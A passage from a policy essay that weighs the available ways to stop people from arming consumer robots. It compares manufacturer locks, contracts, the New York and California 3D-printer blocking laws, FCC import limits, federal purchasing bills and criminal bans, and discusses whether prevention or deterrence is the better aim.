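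Anyone who wants a weapons lock should expect the same problems. DJI's system had a far easier task, because a drone can measure its position precisely and an airport doesn't move. It still blocked many lawful flights, and it lasted only as long as the company was willing to maintain it. A city that relies on a manufacturer's voluntary lock should at least have a contract that forbids the manufacturer from removing it without notice.

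Regulators chose identification instead. Most drones have to broadcast a Remote ID, which DJI compares to a "license plate". It helps police find the pilot but doesn't stop the flight. No similar rule exists for ground robots in the United States. A registration number on larger quadrupeds and humanoids would help investigators when they found an armed robot, but a person planning a crime could remove the number or build a robot without one.

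### What the 3D-printer laws add

In 2026 New York and California decided to require locks on 3D printers to stop them from printing gun parts. Both states were worried about "ghost guns", which police struggle to trace because they have no serial number.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's 3D printer law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*, a printer will have to check each file against a state library of gun designs before it starts. The rule takes effect a year after a state agency sets performance standards, which it can't do until a working group of experts reports. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this approach as addressing the problem "at its source".

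California's 3D printer bill, AB 2047, passed the Assembly by 60 votes to 18 and became law on 26 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Its timetable is even slower. The standards body ASTM first has to produce a technical standard, as Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* (2026) explains. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt its own requirements, and manufacturers get more time after that to comply, according to Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way*. The law covers future sales of consumer printers, so it won't change the ones already in people's homes.

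An earlier version of the bill also made it a crime to disable the lock with intent to make guns, according to an analysis by the California Senate. The final act adds sections only to the Civil Code, according to its title in LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), so legislators seem to have dropped the new crime. Making a gun without a licence remains illegal. A law on robot locks could follow the earlier version and require intent to arm the robot, which would spare owners who only want to repair it.

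EFF opposed New York's plan because the software "surveils every print for forbidden designs". The same objection would apply to a robot that inspected everything an owner attached to it. EFF also objected that the proposed budget made it a felony to possess or share certain design files.

A printer is easier to lock than a robot because it receives a complete description of the object before it makes anything, while a robot receives no such file when someone bolts a box to its back. If experts need years to write a standard for printers, legislators shouldn't expect a reliable one for robots soon. The printer laws wouldn't stop people from printing weapon mounts for robots either, because they cover gun parts, and a bracket that holds a rifle may look exactly like one that holds a camera.

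New York's law has one clause worth copying, on whether the technology is feasible. A robot law could fund independent tests first, and require a lock only if the results were within published limits for missed weapons and false alarms.

### What import and purchasing limits cover

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorize most electronic devices before anyone may sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list can't get authorization unless the Pentagon approves an exception.

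The definition covers machines that move on the ground, work at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) together with any docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). It applies whether or not a robot is armed. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* points out that this includes many vacuum cleaners. The manufacturer's nationality doesn't matter, so a robot that an American company builds abroad can be covered.

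The agencies' reasons were dependence on foreign supply chains and the risk of hacking and spying, not the risk that an owner might fit a gun. The FCC's earlier listing of foreign-made drones, in December 2025, came closer to addressing that risk, because the agencies also feared that drones "could be used for attacks and disruptions", according to an FCC fact sheet (2025).

The new limit also exempts robots that already have authorization, so shops may still import and sell them and owners may keep using them (FCC, 2026). Unitree's share prospectus lists the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 quadrupeds as authorized, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026). Americans can therefore still buy the Go2, the model that appeared with a rifle in the Chinese army's 2025 video. Unitree warned investors that the FCC might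 later withdraw these authorizations, which would affect supply much more.

Over time the limit could still reduce the number of cheap robots in the country. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have about 85% of the world market for humanoids. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after DJI's listing, although tariffs and other trade barriers may explain part of that. Fewer robots would probably mean fewer armed ones, but the limit would be a very badly targeted way to achieve this, because laboratories, farms and fire departments would probably have fewer robots too.

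It could even delay safer designs. If Unitree developed a quadruped that recognized weapons, it could not sell the new model in the United States without the Pentagon's approval, while older models without the feature would stay on sale. Unitree could try to add the feature to an older model through a software update. The FCC allows some updates to authorized robots until at least January 2029, including those that reduce harm to consumers, but it's unclear whether a weapons lock would qualify. New hardware would need special permission, which the FCC first granted for a robot in October 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC could solve this by announcing that it will allow changes whose only purpose is to prevent weaponization.

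Applicants for the Pentagon's approval have to disclose their owners, parts and suppliers, and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. According to Morgan Lewis' account, they don't have to say what they do about customers who arm robots. Adding that requirement would take very little effort.

People who build ground robots at home are largely unaffected, because the FCC listed complete robots and not their motors or computers. The FCC's general rules also let people build up to five devices for their own use without authorization, as long as they don't use a kit or sell the devices. Drone builders face more restrictions because the December 2025 listing includes foreign "critical components", according to Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The current list has exceptions, including one for toy drones.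 The FCC has also asked for comments on banning sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, according to Edwards's *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (2026). Such a ban would at least concern what a drone can do, but it would not cover Haughwout's home-made drone.

#### Limits on what governments buy

Two proposals in Congress concern government purchases. The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, would bar federal agencies from buying ground robots from companies in China and certain other countries and, after a year, from operating them. It would also bar anyone from buying such robots with federal money. A city police department could not use a federal grant to buy a Unitree quadruped, but it could use its own budget, and private buyers could still use their own money.

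The second proposal is part of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). It would not have covered the four-legged Unitree robot that US Marines fitted with a rocket launcher in 2023. The Senate draft would cover a quadruped, but it exempts the Pentagon for research, training and testing in the national interest, so the Marines might have qualified for an exemption. Neither proposal addresses whether a robot carries a weapon, so an agency could arm an American robot and still comply with both.

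### Five robots and five instruments

The table compares a leased robot, a resold robot, a cheap quadruped that its first owner has modified, a home-built ground robot and a robot in a foreign army. The last column assumes that the owner lives somewhere with a ban like H.5444.

| Armed robot | Pledge | Contract | Lock | Import limit | Criminal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased Spot | The manufacturer must not support it | Strong: the manufacturer can take the robot back | Works best, because the manufacturer still owns and services the robot | No effect on robots already authorized | Applies |
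| Resold Spot | The manufacturer can refuse repairs and updates | Weak, unless the first contract set terms for resale | Works while the new owner leaves it in place | No effect | Applies |
| Modified cheap quadruped | The manufacturer may never learn of it | Weak: suing costs more than the robot | Might stop a casual user | No effect on authorized models; keeps out most new ones | Applies |
| Home-built ground robot | No manufacturer to make one | None for the robot; some parts sellers have terms | None, unless the builder adds it | Very little effect | Applies, if police find it |
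| Robot in a foreign army | Only limits what the manufacturer sells and supports | Only binds whoever signed it | Works only if the army leaves it in place | No effect | Does not apply |

The criminal ban is the only instrument that fully applies to a home-built robot, because it doesn't depend on a manufacturer, a signature or a network connection. But violations are hard to detect, since a robot in a locked garage can't be seen from the street. An owner who posts no videos would probably go unnoticed until a neighbour, a relative or a parts seller reported something. Parts sellers such as Holybro are well placed to notice suspicious orders, and a law could protect them from lawsuits if they report one in good faith.

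Several weak measures can support each other against modified cheap quadrupeds, even without a lock that recognizes guns. For example, a weapons clause that each new owner accepts at registration also gives clear notice of the criminal ban, which makes it harder for the owner to claim ignorance in court.

American rules mostly can't reach a foreign army. No American statute will stop Chinese soldiers from arming a quadruped in China, and import limits apply only to robots that enter the United States. The manufacturer can still choose whom it sells to and whose robots it repairs, but Unitree's record shows that this may achieve little. Export controls could keep American parts and chips from a manufacturer, but they would also affect all its civilian customers. Someone drafting a civilian rule should state that it won't disarm foreign soldiers, so that opponents can't later cite soldiers'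 armed robots as proof that it failed.

### Prevention, deterrence and punishment

Much of the disagreement about these rules comes from expecting a rule that serves one purpose to serve another. Prevention makes an act harder whatever the person wants, as a lock or a refused sale does. Deterrence discourages people from trying because they fear being caught or losing something. Punishment comes after the act, and may also keep a dangerous person away from others for a while.

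An analysis of AB 2047 for the California Legislature noted that printing a gun without a licence was already a crime in the state, but that there were "no true barriers" to doing it. Criminal law on robots has the same limit, since a statute can't physically stop someone from attaching a weapon to one. But a ban on possession can still prevent harm, because it lets police seize an armed robot before anyone uses it.

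Opponents of gun and technology laws often object that criminals will ignore them, so the laws restrict only honest people. This is largely right about people who have decided to kill. They can also avoid a seller's terms by building their own robot.

But most of the people known to have armed robots at home were hobbyists who wanted to see whether it worked or to attract viewers, and were not planning to kill anyone. Someone who looks up the law first, as Haughwout reportedly did, might well stop if he found a clear ban. Companies respond to rules too, as Throwflame apparently did with its smaller nozzle for California. An explicit ban on selling armed robots would probably keep most businesses out of the trade, so anyone who wanted one would need the skill to make it.

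Ghost guns offer some evidence about a rule that people do break. California began to regulate their parts and manufacture years before the printer law. Police there recovered 17% fewer ghost guns in crimes in 2025 than a year earlier, and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to the governor's figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). These figures show that a weapon people can make at home doesn't inevitably become more common in crime, but they don't prove that the laws caused the decline. Gun homicides in the state also fell by 19% in 2025, so part of the decline may reflect less gun crime.

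Whether an imperfect rule is worth having depends on how much it burdens the people who obey it. A modest criminal ban would barely affect people who never arm a robot, provided that its definition doesn't cover farmers and researchers, so it would be worthwhile even if it stopped only a few people. A compulsory lock would burden every owner by reducing privacy, making repairs harder or stopping robots for no good reason. Those who propose one should first have to show how many weapons it would catch.
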